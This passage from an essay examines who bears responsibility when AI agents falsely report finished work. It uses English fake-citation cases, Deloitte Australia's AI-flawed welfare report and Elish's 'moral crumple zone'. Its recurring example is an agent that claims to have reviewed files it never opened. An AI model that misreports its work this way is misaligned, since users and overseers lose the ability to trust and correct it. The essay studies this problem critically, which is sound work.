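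The leading English example is *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), in which the Divisional Court considered two cases together. In the first, a barrister challenging a council's treatment of a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using generative AI to write the document, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included fake citations. It found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but referred her to her regulator instead of starting them.

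The second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, is closer to the engineer's situation. A solicitor filed documents containing legal research that his client had done using AI. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The solicitor apologized and explained that he had relied on his client's work. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on a client for legal research, and it referred the solicitor to his regulator too.

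The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them professionally. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. The judges also expected the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent misuse.

*Ayinde* concerned invented cases, but its rule can sensibly be extended to an agent's false claim to have completed a task. If an agent writes "I have verified every citation" and a lawyer files the document without looking the citations up, the lawyer has checked nothing. The court would also be right to treat the filing as the lawyer's own assurance, since judges have to trust that the cases in front of them exist. An engineer usually makes no such professional promise to anyone outside her firm, so it would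 be a mistake to apply the same standard to every message she sends.

The Australian government paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalizes jobseekers who break the conditions of their welfare payments. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would repay the final installment of its fee. In a corrected version of the report, the firm disclosed that it had used a generative AI system. The government said the recommendations had not changed.

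The refund was made by agreement, so it does not establish that Deloitte was legally negligent. As far as the public accounts show, the agent did not claim to have verified the references either. But the government had bought the report from Deloitte, and it sought a remedy from Deloitte when the report proved unreliable. The supplier of the model had no visible part in the settlement.

### Whether the user should always check

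Users have good reason to check an agent's reports, because they know what the work is for and can stop a false report before it spreads. But checking everything an agent tells them would remove much of the reason to use one.

Suppose an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour needs ten minutes to read one of the 40 files carefully. These figures are invented, but they show how much the cost of checking depends on what "checking" means.

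| Check | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the log with the list of files | 5 minutes | about $8 |
| Compare the log, then read the 15 unopened files | 155 minutes | about $258 |
| Read all 40 files | 400 minutes | about $667 |

If a user reads all 40 files she asked an agent to review, she saves no time by delegating the review, although the agent might still notice something she missed. She can read the agent's log in five minutes and find out that its report is false. She needs to read more only if the log shows a gap.

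Suppose one review in ten has a gap like this, and one review in a hundred leads to a $5,000 loss because of an unread file. Checking the log every time, and reading the missing files when needed, would cost an average of about $33 per review and prevent an average loss of $50. Reading everything would cost $667 and prevent the same loss, so it would make sense only if the possible loss was above about $67,000 or if she had reason to doubt the agent's judgment about the files it did open. The right amount of checking therefore depends on the stakes, and is higher for a payments service than for an office lunch menu.

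The calculation assumes that she has a log. Without one, she might ask the agent to quote a line from each of several files, but correct quotes would prove little, because the agent could open the files after she asks. Some users also lack the skill to judge what they find. Lemkin could notice that his app had stopped working, but a person who vibe codes because he can't program is unlikely to spot a subtle defect by reading the code. Telling him to review the code does little to protect him, but it gives the supplier a defense.

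Professional standards also leave room for delegation. Enyo Law report the UKJT's suggestion that an auditor could be negligent for not using AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, which humans could not review in practice. An auditor who must use AI for this reason can't also have a duty to repeat all its work by hand. She could reasonably confirm that the system received every transaction, test it on known frauds, and examine a sample of its results. Lawyers must check more under *Ayinde* because they can look up every case in a document, and a single invented one can mislead a court.

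### The moral crumple zone

A rule that users must check an agent's reports also affects who gets blamed when they don't. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When such a system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense.

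One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel indicated that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. The operators made serious mistakes, and much of the early blame fell on them, but the light was very close to a false report of completed work.

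The engineer could end up in the same position. Suppose her employer gives her 30 agent reviews to approve each day, doesn't provide the logs, and posts every report under her name. Its policy is that a human approves each release. When the double charges appear, the company can point to her approval. The policy makes her responsible for the reports, but she couldn't realistically check them, because she had about 15 minutes for work that would take almost seven hours by hand.

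The obvious reply is that a person who signs something vouches for it. Nobody forced the barrister in *Ayinde* to cite cases she hadn't read. The release manager can't inspect all the code, so he has to be able to trust an engineer who says "I reviewed it." If she could excuse herself by saying an agent had misled her, her assurance would be worth no more than the agent's. Elish's argument doesn't require accepting that excuse, because it concerns people who have little control.

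Vouching for a review justifies blaming a person if she chose her words, had the time and information to check them, and knew that someone would rely on them. It is a weak reason to blame her if her employer attached her name automatically or made checking impossible. To tell these cases apart, a court or manager should ask what would have happened if she had refused to approve the review. She had some real control if she could have delayed the release, but her approval was mostly a formality if another employee would have approved it instead.

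Experiments on blame partly support Elish's worry. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The engineer's case resembles the crashes with two errors, since the agent made a false report and she failed to catch it, though people may react differently to a software defect than to a death.

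Hohenstein and Jung found a shift in the other direction in *AI as a moral crumple zone* (2020). They had people talk through a messaging app, which in some cases offered replies suggested by AI. When a conversation went badly, participants who had seen AI suggestions held their human partner less responsible and assigned some of the responsibility to the AI. An engineer who writes "The agent says it reviewed it" may therefore get more sympathy from her colleagues than one who writes "I reviewed it", even if neither opened the log.
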